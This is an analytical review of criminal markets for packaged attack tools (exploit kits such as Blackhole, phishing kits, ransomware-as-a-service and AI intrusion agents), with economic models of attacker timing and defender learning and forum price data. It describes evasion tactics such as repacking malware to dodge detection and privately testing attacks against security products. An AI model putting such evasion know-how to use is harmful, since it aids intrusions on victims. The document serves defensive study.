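# Markets for tested attack tools, and how fast defenders learn from them

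## What a tested attack for sale is, and what defenders have to learn

Criminals who break into computers for money seldom build every tool themselves. Since at least 2006 they have bought and rented attacks that someone else wrote, tested and put behind a control panel, and AI agents that carry out intrusions are now traded in much the same way. Buyers can attack sooner than they could alone, but defenders see the same product repeatedly, so they may also learn sooner how to stop it. Which effect is larger depends partly on what a buyer gets.

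Blackhole was the most widely used exploit kit in 2012. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to do what the system should not allow. An *exploit kit* is a rented or sold server that tries a bundle of exploits on each visitor's device and installs the customer's malware. A week on a server already set up by Blackhole's author cost $200, according to the advertisement reproduced in Szappanos's *Inside a Black Hole* (2012). The customer had to supply the malware and get people to visit the server, for instance through spam or a hacked legitimate website. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how the kit identified each visitor's operating system, browser and plugins, sent a matching exploit, and installed the customer's file if the exploit succeeded. Blackhole's author registered the web addresses and kept the exploits up to date.

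The customer never had to see the exploit code, and would have struggled to read it. Szappanos examined a leaked copy of the kit and found that most of the server code was encrypted with a commercial product, under a licence that let it run at only 28 sites.

Four parties took part in an arrangement like this. Developers found flaws and wrote exploits. The seller assembled the exploits into a service and supported it. Customers supplied the visitors and the malware, and made money from the infected machines. The victims were people with out-of-date software who had opened a web page. One person can fill two of these roles. Paunch, Blackhole's author, both wrote and sold the kit, but still bought some exploits from others. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that Paunch worked with a broker who had announced a $100,000 budget for new ones. Some customers handed over more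 of the work to services that sold finished infections. Grier and colleagues describe how the customer of such a service supplied a file and paid for each batch of machines it was installed on.

### A name for the product

This reference uses its own term, *validated attack agent*, for a packaged attack tool, scripted or AI-driven, that someone tested against a defined kind of target before passing it to someone else. Security researchers have no established name for this whole class of goods. *Packaging* means turning a working attack into a product that a buyer can use without understanding how it works.

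The definition excludes code that a researcher publishes to prove that a flaw is real, because nobody has made it usable by a novice. It also excludes a tool that a gang builds and keeps to itself. The word "agent" is a stretch for a script that makes no decisions, but the buyer of a script relies on somebody else's test, just as the buyer of an AI system does.

### What the seller may have tested

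"Tested" can mean that the attack works on a given version of a program, that security products don't detect it, or that an unskilled buyer can run it. An attack can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

*MalwareLab*, by Allodi, Kotov and Massacci, provides the best evidence on whether kits work as sold. The researchers ran leaked kits against their own machines. Their first experiment failed. They expected exploits to succeed some of the time, depending on the state of the browser's memory, but each one worked either always or never. They then tested ten kits on plausible home computers, using thirty random combinations of software for each period, drawn from 247 versions of five common programs. The kits lost effectiveness at very different rates. Eleonore infected about half of the machines with software from 2006 to 2008, then fell to its minimum within the next two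 years. Bleeding Life, a 2010 kit, did best on machines from 2009 to 2011 and infected none after that. Crimepack and Shaman's Dream had lower peaks but kept infecting some machines across the whole span. The results depend on the assumption that people run programs released within two years of each other, which the researchers call folk knowledge. Still, a true claim that an exploit works can clearly stop being true, and the buyer cannot tell from the claim when that will happen.

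Sellers prefer to quote the percentage of visitors their exploits succeed against. Allodi and colleagues put the usual advertised rate at 15 to 25 percent. The seller of MPack, an early kit, claimed 45 to 50 percent, according to *MPack Analysis* (Sachs, 2007). Grier and colleagues found a rate of 9 to 14 percent in screenshots of Blackhole's own control panel. These rates depend on the visitors as much as on the exploits, since everyone with a patched browser counts as a failure.

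A claim that security products miss the attack usually stops being true much sooner. Burgess (2022), in *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web*, gives the example of a guarantee that 80 percent of antivirus programs will fail to detect a piece of malware for 72 hours. Sellers can make such promises because of *repacking*, which keeps the same flaw and exploit but changes the outer form of a known attack so that existing detection no longer recognises it. A separate trade does only repacking. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), an analysis of an underground forum, describes malware operators who need their malware repacked after every detection, often within hours. Paunch rented out the same service as an extra.

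Evidence that unskilled buyers can run these tools is more indirect. Sellers offer technical support, which suggests that customers need it. The administrator of the leaked Blackhole server had also chosen a password so common that Szappanos recovered it with a standard cracking tool in about a third of a second. Evidently, someone who knew little about security could operate the most successful attack product of its time.

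### Three older products

Exploit kits have the longest record. Researchers at the security firm Sophos found WebAttacker in the spring of 2006, Miller reported that April in *Spyware For The Masses* (2006). It sold on a Russian website for less than $20, including technical support, and a Sophos analyst told eWeek that skill was no longer a barrier to entry. MPack followed within months. *Evolution of Exploit Kits*, by Chen and Li, traces it to three Russian programmers and dates its first complete version to December 2006. By June 2007 one MPack campaign, mostly in Italy, had compromised at least 80,000 internet addresses, according to an analysis Sachs published. Blackhole appeared as a test version in August 2010 and went through ten releases in about two years. Russian police arrested its developer, Paunch, in October 2013. Group-IB, a Russian security firm that helped the investigation,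 counted more than 1,000 customers at the time.

A *phishing kit* is a set of ready-made fake login pages with software that collects what victims type, and criminals often rent it as *phishing-as-a-service*. It needs no software flaw, because the victim hands over the password. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, analyzed 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and repeatedly found the same three parts: page templates that imitate banks or mail services, a channel that sends the stolen data to the phisher, and a filter that tries to keep security scanners away. Quality varied, and 284 of the kits had no filter. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) reports that the people who write the kits and the people who send the emails typically belong to different groups. A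 recent example is Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service that intercepts live logins to get past the extra code that many sites ask for. Microsoft (2026) put its output at tens of millions of fraudulent emails a month. The most important test of a phishing kit is whether the page still looks like the real one and the captured login still works. The imitated company can make a kit fail on both counts by redesigning its site.

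Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *ransomware-as-a-service*, developers supply the ransomware and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The developers can test that their program locks files quickly and, just as important for business, that the key they sell unlocks them. They cannot test the break-in, which is left to the affiliates. The package is therefore less complete than an exploit kit, and affiliates fill the gap with their own skill or other people's products. Chen and Li found criminals using the SweetOrange exploit kit to deliver ransomware in 2014. A kit seller collects rent whether or not anyone gets infected, but a ransomware developer on commission earns nothing from a failed attack, and so has a reason to choose affiliates carefully and keep the product working after the sale.

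### What an AI agent adds

All of these products follow steps that their developers set in advance. Blackhole adapted to each visitor, but only by picking from its stock of exploits, and if none fitted, the attack ended. The AI agents now appearing in attacks are language models with access to tools such as a command line. An agent runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. If a program is missing or a password fails, it can try something that the seller never wrote down.

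This changes what a seller can promise after testing. In the MalwareLab experiment, an exploit that worked once on a given machine worked every time, so a seller could learn nearly everything about that version from one careful trial. An agent may succeed on a system the seller never tried, and may also fail on one where it succeeded the day before. To describe it honestly, the seller would have to give a success rate over many runs against a kind of target, which is harder to establish and harder for a buyer to check. The buyer may need even less skill, since the agent can handle some of the surprises that buyers used to take to technical support.

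Copies of a script behave alike, but two runs of an agent may leave different traces, so a defender's rule that catches one run may miss the next. If a company hosts the agent's model, the company can notice the misuse and close the account. That isn't possible if the agent uses an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

### Two clocks

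Comparing the speed of attackers and defenders requires timing each side separately. The attackers' time starts when someone willing to use a flaw learns of it, and ends when the attack is in mass use. In between, attackers build a working exploit, test it and package it. The flaw may be a *zero-day*, which has no fix yet, or an *n-day*, which is already public or patched but still open on many machines. *Packaging lag* is the time between an attack first becoming possible and its sale or release as a tested package.

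Sellers can lengthen that lag on purpose. Paunch also backed a far more expensive kit called Cool, which got new exploits first. KrebsOnSecurity reports that a researcher known as Kafeine publicised one exploit's use in Cool and saw the same exploit in Blackhole about a week later. The same thing happened in mid-November with a Java flaw that Oracle had patched in October. Publicity had probably already made the exploit less valuable, so there was little to lose by selling it to the mass market. Owners of good exploits fear *burning an attack*, which means using or spreading it so widely that defenders capture it and it stops working. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found signs of a similar path across a whole Russian market, where exploits that sellers first offered singly seemed to reappear later in kits.

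Defenders' response time runs from the first sighting of an attack, through analysis and a fix or detection rule, until most machines have that fix or rule. *Defender learning* covers everything defenders do better after seeing an attack: patches, detection rules, blocklists, shared warnings, arrests and changed designs. Packaging attacks as kits helps defenders, because one captured copy carries information about every customer. Each buyer of a kit ran it on different domains, but the rest of the web address kept the kit author's format. When Grier and colleagues grouped the malicious addresses on a list from Google by format, ten groups covered 92 percent of them.

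Analysis can still be slow. Blackhole's server code leaked in May 2011, but in October 2012 Szappanos could find no comprehensive study of it. The encryption that protected the code from thieves had also kept analysts out. Installing fixes often takes even longer. Chen and Li's list of flaws that kits were using in 2014 includes one in Adobe Reader with a 2010 catalogue number.

Some of what defenders learn also stays useful longer than the rest. Blocking a web address does little harm to a seller who has others. In Grier and colleagues' data, the domains that hosted exploit kits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, and the kits then moved to other domains. A rule that recognises a file works until the file is repacked. A patch permanently stops the exploit, but only on machines that install it. Design changes have the broadest effect. After Microsoft hardened Internet Explorer against a common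 type of memory error, Chen and Li saw only one more exploit for that browser enter the kits, whose developers moved on to Adobe Flash.

The usual way to compare attackers' and defenders' timing is *time to exploit*, the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. The number is negative if the attack came first. The first known use may come later than the first actual use. Burgess describes a Windows flaw that Microsoft disclosed in February 2015. Within a month a working exploit for it was on sale on a dark-web market, and about five months after that a security firm discovered that Dyre, a banking trojan, was using it. Counting to that discovery gives a time to exploit of roughly half a year, although anyone with the money could have bought the exploit in March. Dyre's operators may have waited until summer to use it, or they may have been using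 it unnoticed since spring. A falling time to exploit can therefore mean faster attackers, more watchful defenders, or both.

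## Theory: how selling an attack changes the race between attackers and defenders

Anyone who bought that Windows exploit in March 2015 had to send money to an anonymous criminal for code that nobody had yet seen in an attack. Markets like this should work badly. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) describes the chat channels where criminals traded stolen identities and phishing kits as "lemon markets", where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. In the standard example, people who can't judge a used car will pay only what a bad one is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. "Rippers", who cheated the people they traded with, did the same damage in the chat channels.

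An exploit is hard to sell because a buyer who reads the code to check that it works no longer needs to pay for it. Demonstrating it publicly is also risky, because a security company may be watching.

A test before the sale solves part of the problem. The buyer sets up a machine like those of the intended victims, the seller attacks it remotely, and the buyer sees the result without seeing the code. A forum administrator whom both sides trust can also run the test. Renting out a server, as Blackhole's author did, also lets customers see results without seeing the code, and they can stop paying when the infections stop.

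A buyer cannot learn from the test how long the attack will keep working or how many other people have it. Another copy costs the seller almost nothing, so a seller who has promised exclusivity is tempted to sell again, and each extra user makes defenders likely to capture the attack sooner. Rental also helps here, because a seller who rents out an exploit loses income when it stops working, while one who sells it outright has already been paid.

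AI agents are harder to test because their results vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 74 percent of attempts will pass ten trials in a row about one time in twenty. A seller can also run the agent fifty times and show the buyer a recording of the best run.

### Why attackers keep using an old exploit

Someone has to pay for the exploit and its testing before the first sale. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that these costs hardly depend on how many people use the result. Two hundred buyers can therefore split a cost that would deter any one of them alone.

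*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) presents a theory of mass attacks based on this kind of cost. In the model, attackers won't pay for a new exploit while the old one still earns enough. Much security advice instead assumes that attackers will sooner or later use every flaw they can.

Suppose there are N machines, and a share θ of them has the flaw that the attacker already exploits. Owners install fixes at a rate λ, so after a time t the attacker can still infect Nθe^(−λt) machines. Keeping the old attack going costs next to nothing, because repacking takes minutes and software can do it. A new exploit costs a lump sum C and opens up an additional share of machines, Δθ. If each machine brings in revenue r and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ, the best moment to switch is

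T* = (1/δ) × ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × N × Δθ ]

C/r is the number of infections needed to pay for the new exploit. The attacker switches later if the new exploit costs more and sooner if it opens up more new machines. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program opens up no new machines, so attackers should mostly stick to one exploit per version. Faster patching makes the wait longer in this formula because it also shortens the time during which the next exploit earns money.

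The formula is better at predicting whether a change lengthens or shortens the wait than at predicting how long the wait will be. Using ordinary discount rates, Allodi and colleagues derived a minimum wait of roughly 100 to 400 days. Attack records that the security firm Symantec had collected by 2013 broadly fit the theory, and about a fifth of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The main exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers exploited two flaws that affected the same version. One exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the other, so C was close to zero, and the theory predicts a quick second exploit when C is that low.

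Besides work aversion, possible explanations are that very few people can write good exploits or that buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other. The researchers doubt that a shortage of skill is the cause, since several sellers compete in the underground markets. But the data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe all the exploit writers at work.

An attacker who can buy a new attack pays only its price instead of all of C, so it makes sense to switch earlier. The seller still has to expect enough customers to cover C, and attackers who are happy with last year's kit are unlikely to buy a new one. A market would therefore be slow to bring out new attacks but quick to spread them.

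AI agents lower C. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents will make it worthwhile to attack obscure and poorly maintained software that was never worth an expert's time, and that even a low success rate can be profitable when each attempt is cheap. If C falls to nothing, the work-averse model reduces to the older model of an attacker who uses any flaw available. Defenders would also gain less from catching an exploit, because its owner loses what a replacement costs, which used to be a lot.

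### When to use an attack, and what selling copies does

Some owners of a working attack have reason to hold it back. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using an attack now and saving it, mainly with governments in mind. The owner of an attack on a particular target knows how much is at stake today but not how much will be at stake next year. Using the attack may reveal it, but if the owner waits, somebody may find and fix the flaw.

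They describe an attack by two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work if the owner doesn't. The owner picks a threshold and attacks whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a dollar next period. The value V of owning the attack is then

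V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

which rearranges to

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

P − S is how much using the attack now reduces the chance of being able to use it again. When this difference is large, waiting is worthwhile. High persistence raises the best threshold for using the attack, and high stealth lowers it.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and assume that each use halves the attack's chance of survival. If an unused attack is certain to survive, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher. If it has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, the owner should use it at once, whatever the roll. A stolen card number is worth about the same this year as next, so criminals should attack as soon as possible and keep going as long as possible.

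In their paper, a busy market in zero-days sends more people looking for flaws, which makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw that an attacker already holds and sell it to the intended target. Persistence falls, owners use their attacks sooner, and prices drop. The effect may be small, though, since by their own benchmark independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years.

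Selling copies of the same attack should matter a good deal more, because defenders can catch the attack when one owner uses it while another waits. Suppose that each use, by anyone, halves the attack's chance of survival. A sole owner then has a persistence of 1 and a stealth of 0.5. These fall to 0.5 and 0.25 if one other owner uses the attack every year, and to 0.25 and 0.125 if two others do. In the die game, the lowest roll worth using falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1, so with two other active users there is no reason to wait.

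A copy also loses value as more people own one. It is worth 7.7 to a sole owner but only 3.9 to each of three owners, barely more than the average of 3.5 from a single immediate use. Three copies together are worth 11.8, more than one exclusive copy, so the seller still gains by selling, as long as the buyers attack different victims. A seller can gain more by charging a few people for early access and selling to everyone later, as Paunch did with Cool and Blackhole.

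Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, objected that the original model defines the stakes too vaguely and leaves out what an attacker may lose after being discovered, such as good relations with an ally. They added a loss term. When gains and losses stay constant over time, the best choice in their model is to attack immediately if the expected gains outweigh the losses, and never otherwise. The loss term matters for a market because the person who carries out an attack runs most of the risk of being traced to it. A developer too cautious to attack anyone can sell to someone less cautious, so an attack that would have gone unused gets used. Sellers also run risks, as Paunch's arrest showed.

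### A worked example

Sales therefore lead to earlier attacks and earlier captures. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Each buyer attacks once a day, and each attack has a 1 percent chance of giving defenders a usable copy. After the first capture, a fix takes 30 days to reach everyone, and for simplicity it protects nobody until the last day.

| | One buyer | 200 buyers |
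|---|---|---|
| Average time to first capture | 100 days | half a day |
| Attacks before capture | about 100 | about 100 |
| Attacks while the fix spreads | 30 | 6,000 |
| Total attacks | about 130 | about 6,100 |
| Working life of the product | about 130 days | about 30 days |

Defenders catch the popular product 200 times sooner, but after the same number of attacks. Their chance of catching it depends on how many attacks take place, and more buyers only make those attacks happen faster. After the capture, the fix spreads at the same speed however many people are attacking, so more buyers can carry out more attacks while it spreads.

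If c is the chance of capture per attack, n the number of attacks a day and D the number of days the fix takes, the expected total number of attacks is 1/c + nD. With more than three buyers, most of the attacks happen after defenders know about the product. With 200 buyers, doubling the chance of capture would prevent only about 50 attacks, while halving the time to a fix would prevent 3,000. Faster patching therefore helps more than better sensors against a market, though the reverse is true against a lone attacker.

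Defenders get their copy by the 69th attack half the time, but sometimes it takes several hundred attacks. If the fix spread evenly over the 30 days, roughly half of the 6,000 later attacks would hit protected machines. Some buyers might also stop attacking when they hear of the capture, and others might attack faster.

What the buyers would have done without the product matters more. If they would have done nothing, the sale raised the total from 130 attacks to 6,100. If each of the 200 would have built a different tool that was just as good, defenders would have had to catch every tool separately, at about 130 attacks each, or 26,000 in all. On these numbers, the sale reduces the total if at least 47 of the 200 buyers, about a quarter, could have built their own tools. That was unlikely for the customers of Blackhole, which a novice could run. It becomes more likely as AI agents let novices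 build attacks without buying anything.

### Repacking

Real sellers change their product during the 30 days it takes the fix to spread. Suppose security companies need two days to recognise each new variant of a tool. If the seller repacks it once a week, it goes undetected for two days out of every seven, and detection works for the other five, or about 71 percent of the time. If the seller repacks it daily, detection never works, because each variant is replaced before anyone has a rule for it.

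If detection blocked every attack that used a recognised variant, and defenders took two days to respond to each new variant, about 1,700 of the 6,000 later attacks in the example would get through when the tool was repacked weekly. All 6,000 would get through if it was repacked daily, and cutting the response time to one day would not change that. Defenders would have to respond in less than a day, and at twelve hours detection would work half the time.

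Repacking an attack doesn't get it past a patch, and rules that look for what an attack does on the machine last longer than rules that look for a particular file. Allodi and colleagues note that they would have to revise the assumptions of their work-averse model if defenders widely deployed detection that could identify any variant of an attack.

One seller can repack an attack tool for 200 customers, so a market also lets buyers share the cost of repacking. An AI agent may not need this service if it varies its methods from one victim to the next, as Zhuo and colleagues expect.

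### Is a break-in easier to check than a defence?

Computer security researchers have proposed many reasons why attackers or defenders should have a lasting advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine for each side. The reasons favouring attackers include the claim that they need only one success, while those favouring defenders include the claim that attackers must get through every defence. Lohn concluded that AI would help each side in some ways and that no single answer covers them all.

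A more recent argument is that AI learns to attack faster than it learns to defend. An AI system improves fastest at a task when a computer can easily check each attempt. A break-in is easy to check because the attacker either controls the machine at the end or doesn't. Nobody can check a defence this way, since that would mean trying every possible attack. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, a commentary by an analyst firm, describes defence as lacking an easy-to-use "oracle", a source of reliable yes-or-no answers. The commentary is weak evidence, but its reasoning can be tested independently.

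*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models attackers who learn from failure. Each defence blocks an attacker until they find a way through, after which they can always pass it. In one example, the target has 15 defences, each takes about 20 tries to break, and every try carries a 5 percent risk of detection. A single attacker has about one chance in two million of getting through unnoticed. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 5 percent.

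Lohn assumes that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves for fear that defenders will learn of them, but sellers share theirs with buyers. A seller can buy the same security products that defenders use, fail 285 times in a private laboratory, and sell the route that finally worked. If the buyer then needs only one try per defence, the chance of passing all 15 unnoticed is about 46 percent. This is an extreme case, because the victim's defences must match the laboratory's exactly. Still, cheap private testing could take away the protection that defenders get from seeing attackers' failed attempts.

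The argument is much weaker for repairing a known flaw, because a captured exploit gives the defender an easy way to test a fix. The defender applies the fix, runs the exploit again to see whether it still works, then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. Defenders don't have this test until they capture the exploit, which is likely to happen sooner when a seller has hundreds of customers than when an attacker works alone. A fix that stops this exploit may still leave a close variant working. Mathematical proofs can sometimes help here by showing that a program cannot make a certain kind of error, but they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to rule out.

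Attackers can't test everything easily either. A seller can find out in an afternoon whether an exploit gives access to a machine and whether common antivirus programs detect it. But nobody can find out in a lab whether a victim's staff will later notice something odd, or whether a company will pay a ransom. Attackers learn these things slowly, one victim at a time, and the buyer may never tell the seller.

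Attackers probably learn to find and use flaws faster than defenders learn to stop them, but that advantage mostly disappears once a defender has a copy of the attack. Defenders can still be slow for other reasons. Futurum Group reports that only 75 of 530 flaws Anthropic had reported to software maintainers had patches at the time of the count. A shortage of good tests may explain some of that backlog, but so could a shortage of people with time to write, review and release fixes.

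### What one victim can teach the others

The worked example assumed that one capture eventually protects everyone, which requires victims to share what they learn. Suppose the same 200 buyers spread their attacks evenly over 1,000 companies, so that each company is attacked once every five days. If every company had to learn from its own captures, the average wait for the first one would be 500 days, compared with half a day if they pooled them.

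Defenders, like attackers, pay a fixed cost to analyse an attack and almost nothing to pass on the result. But a published detection rule protects more people as it spreads, while an exploit that everyone has seen soon loses its value. Attackers who share an exploit with strangers also risk revealing it to a security company, a risk that defenders don't face when they share their results. This may be the best reason to think that markets help defenders, since a seller who wants more customers has to sell to more strangers.

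Lohn's model leaves out this benefit because it treats each attacker separately. When a defender changes a stolen password or patches a program because of one attacker, that also shuts out every other attacker relying on the same weakness. The model therefore underestimates defence against a product that many people share, although its assumption that attackers never share is too optimistic.

How much one capture teaches depends on how alike the attacks are. If 200 buyers run identical scripts against the same company, Lohn points out, they will typically all succeed or all fail, so the company faces roughly one attack's worth of risk. Attempts that really differ from each other give the attackers many more chances. With n defences that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of A independent attacks gets through is

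L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴬ

A single attack has about a 0.02 percent chance of getting through ten weak defences that each fail 43 percent of the time. Two hundred identical copies still have a 0.02 percent chance, but 200 independent attempts together have about a 4 percent chance. The chance of getting through all n defences, pⁿ, shrinks very fast as n grows. Six or seven more equally weak defences would cancel out the extra 199 attempts, and 16 or 17 would cancel out a millionfold increase in attempts.

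This relies on the defences failing independently of one another, and a validated attack agent puts that in doubt. Its seller has tried many attacks and kept one that gets past all the usual products together. A company that runs those products therefore learns little about its risk from combining their separate failure rates. A defence that the seller couldn't test against, such as an unusual way of separating networks, helps more than another popular product. Extra defences also cost money and slow people down, which Lohn acknowledges, and small companies can least afford them.

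Defenders don't always want to share, either. A company may prefer to keep a break-in quiet, and a government that reports a flaw to the software's maker can no longer use it against a rival. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* models the government's choice as a game in which states either report flaws or keep them for attack. The paper analyzes two versions of the game, and in both, at least one state has an incentive to choose attack. A government that keeps a flaw secret also leaves it open to criminals. If somebody later sells an exploit for it, defenders start learning only when they first capture the exploit, when they could already have had a patch.

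### More effort on both sides

AI gives attackers and defenders more capacity at the same time, so it matters what happens when both grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked this out for zero-days. A program contains N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them at random, and the defender's effort finds D and fixes them. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with

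A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. Take a program with ten flaws and two sides that work equally hard. If each finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 usable zero-days. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. At eight it is back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A small effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. A large enough effort helps the defender, because eventually no flaws remain to be found.

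They compare it to a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. In their analysis of missile attacks on a ship, some interceptors always miss, so doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the expected hits.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Both assumptions matter for AI. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If programmers add flaws faster than anyone can find them, the defender will never find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous, but thought it would favour defence in the long run if the tools became good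 enough.

A market lets attackers move up this curve without working harder. If five sellers each find a different flaw and offer it to the same customers, the victims face the same threat as if one attacker had found all five. Garfinkel and Dafoe already count everyone with an interest in fixing the software as one defender, and selling to each other lets attackers pool their work too. Sales also lead to captures, which reveal flaws to the defender, but the model has only one round, so no one in it can learn from an attack.

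The formula also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, but much of the money from exploit kits came from flaws whose fixes people hadn't installed. Suppose that both sides find all ten flaws and the fixes reach 80 percent of machines. The formula gives the attacker nothing, but all ten exploits still work on the other 20 percent, and anyone can study the published fixes to find the flaws. Defenders therefore have to get fixes installed as well as find flaws.

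This is a particular problem for organisations that are slow to update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about these organisations, and draws on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that extra effort tends to favour attackers when overall investment is low. For a large software company, investment may be high enough that more AI on both sides makes it safer. For a small hospital that uses the company's products, investment may still be so low that more AI makes it less safe. A seller whose exploit no longer works on the company's own computers can still sell it to people who attack hospitals.

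## Observation of the markets: what is sold, how it is tested and what it costs

The administrators of the better criminal markets turn strangers away, so most of what outsiders know about products and prices comes from a few researchers who got in. Luca Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity before a Russian-language forum admitted him. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, he calls the forum RuMarket to protect that identity. Applicants had to show that they controlled other accounts on related hacking forums and had been active there. The administrators introduced these checks after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013. That member may have been Paunch, since Blackhole was among the kits on offer. Once admitted, Allodi collected adverts, replies and prices dating from July 2010 to April 2017.

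### Seven years of adverts

Sellers on RuMarket usually named the flaw their code used, by its number in the public catalogue of software flaws, instead of showing the code. A buyer can look up the number to check whether the flaw is as serious as the seller says, but not whether the exploit works. Allodi first drew 50 posts at random and found 19 adverts among them. The nine that gave catalogue numbers averaged 58 replies each, and five of them showed signs of a sale. The five that described nothing specific averaged 13 replies, and only one seems to have led to a sale. The only zero-day on offer got 44 replies but apparently no buyer.

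Allodi then searched the forum's commercial section for catalogue numbers and went through about 3,000 posts. He excluded sellers with a reputation for cheating, which left 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 flaws in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. Most packages were single exploits, which buyers had to combine with their own malware and deliver themselves. Malware bundles used an exploit to give malware more control over a machine it was already on. Exploit kits were for rent, and Allodi used the price of about three weeks' rental.

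| | Single exploits | Malware bundles | Exploit kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Median price | $3,000 | $1,250 | $400 |
| Price range | $100–8,000 | $420–4,000 | $150–2,000 |
| Median number of exploits | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Median age of exploits new to the forum | 75 days | 185 days (one exploit) | 294 days |

At the median price, a kit customer paid less than $60 per exploit for three weeks, compared with $3,000 to buy one outright. Renting the kit for a year at that rate would cost about $7,000, so kits were cheap mainly for people who wanted to start small. Longer rentals were discounted. Burgess lists a 2011 Blackhole licence at $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year. Kit prices on RuMarket fell over the period, while the price of malware bundles rose. Allodi suspected that cheap kits attracted would-be criminals and so increased the total number of attacks.

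Selling to criminals also paid at least as well as reporting flaws to the software's maker. Most of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less, while the median exploit on RuMarket cost around $2,000 after Allodi divided the price of larger packages among their contents. A forum seller can also sell the same exploit more than once, whereas Google pays only once.

Allodi's figures on how exploits lose value are weaker. A regression suggests that Java exploits get cheaper quickly as they age, while those for Microsoft and Adobe software keep their price. But the sample had only five standalone Java exploits, four of which were sold together for $100 and the fifth alone for $5,000.

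### How long packaging took

Half of the new single exploits reached the forum within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure, and a quarter within 40 days. Exploits that first appeared in a kit took a median of 294 days, and the oldest was nearly five years old. These ages are the closest thing to a direct measurement of packaging lag. They describe only this forum, though, and an exploit that was new there may have been on sale elsewhere for years.

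Allodi estimates that the lag before exploits arrived shrank by about 30 percent a year, so a lag of 300 days in 2011 would have fallen to about 50 days by 2016. Some of this drop may come from a change in what people were selling. Kit authors brought a large batch of exploits to the forum in 2011, and kit exploits tend to be old. Single exploits, which are newer when they arrive, made up most of the later growth, so the average age would have dropped somewhat even if nobody had worked faster.

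New exploits were also rare, as the work-averse model predicts. The typical gap between new exploits for the same company's software was about six months, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 400 days. Fifty-seven flaws in almost seven years is about eight a year, while the public catalogue grew by thousands a year.

### From single exploit to kit

Some exploits appeared in one package after another. Sellers offered an exploit for a 2015 Flash flaw three times on its own before it appeared in a kit. From cases like this, Allodi suggests an "exploit chain", in which the most reliable single exploits later go into kits for mass use. If so, the people who buy single exploits test them for the kit authors, on real victims. Defenders who watched the single sales would also get some warning of what the kits would contain.

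The evidence for the chain is thin. Allodi had no measure of reliability, so nothing shows that kit authors chose the best exploits rather than the cheapest. Some exploits went the other way, from kits to single sale or into malware bundles. The gap between 75 and 294 days doesn't support the chain either, because Allodi measured an exploit's age only when it first appeared on the forum. The kit figure therefore covers only exploits that had not been sold singly there before.

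Many kit exploits originated outside the market. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an analysis of 18 exploits used by the 20 leading kits. In all 18, the crucial code came from a security researcher, a security firm's blog or an attack built for espionage. However, Cool, the expensive kit that Paunch backed, included original exploits, and Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) linked the kit to a wave of online extortion.

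### Did the exploits end up in attacks?

Allodi compared 78 of the exploits, all advertised on the forum before April 2016, with the security firm Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. Symantec had seen 66 of them in use. With other factors held constant, the odds that Symantec had seen an exploit were roughly twice as high if its advert had twice as many replies, and roughly half as high if its price was double. Symantec had seen 93 percent of the exploits for critical flaws and 62 percent of the others.

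Cheap exploits may well cause more attacks, but Allodi claims only a correlation, and there are other explanations. Forum members may have been discussing an exploit because attackers were already using it, and the comparison doesn't show whether the discussion or the attacks came first. Expensive exploits may have gone to a few careful buyers whose victims rarely appear in records that mostly cover ordinary consumers' computers. The comparison also depends on just 12 exploits that Symantec had not seen.

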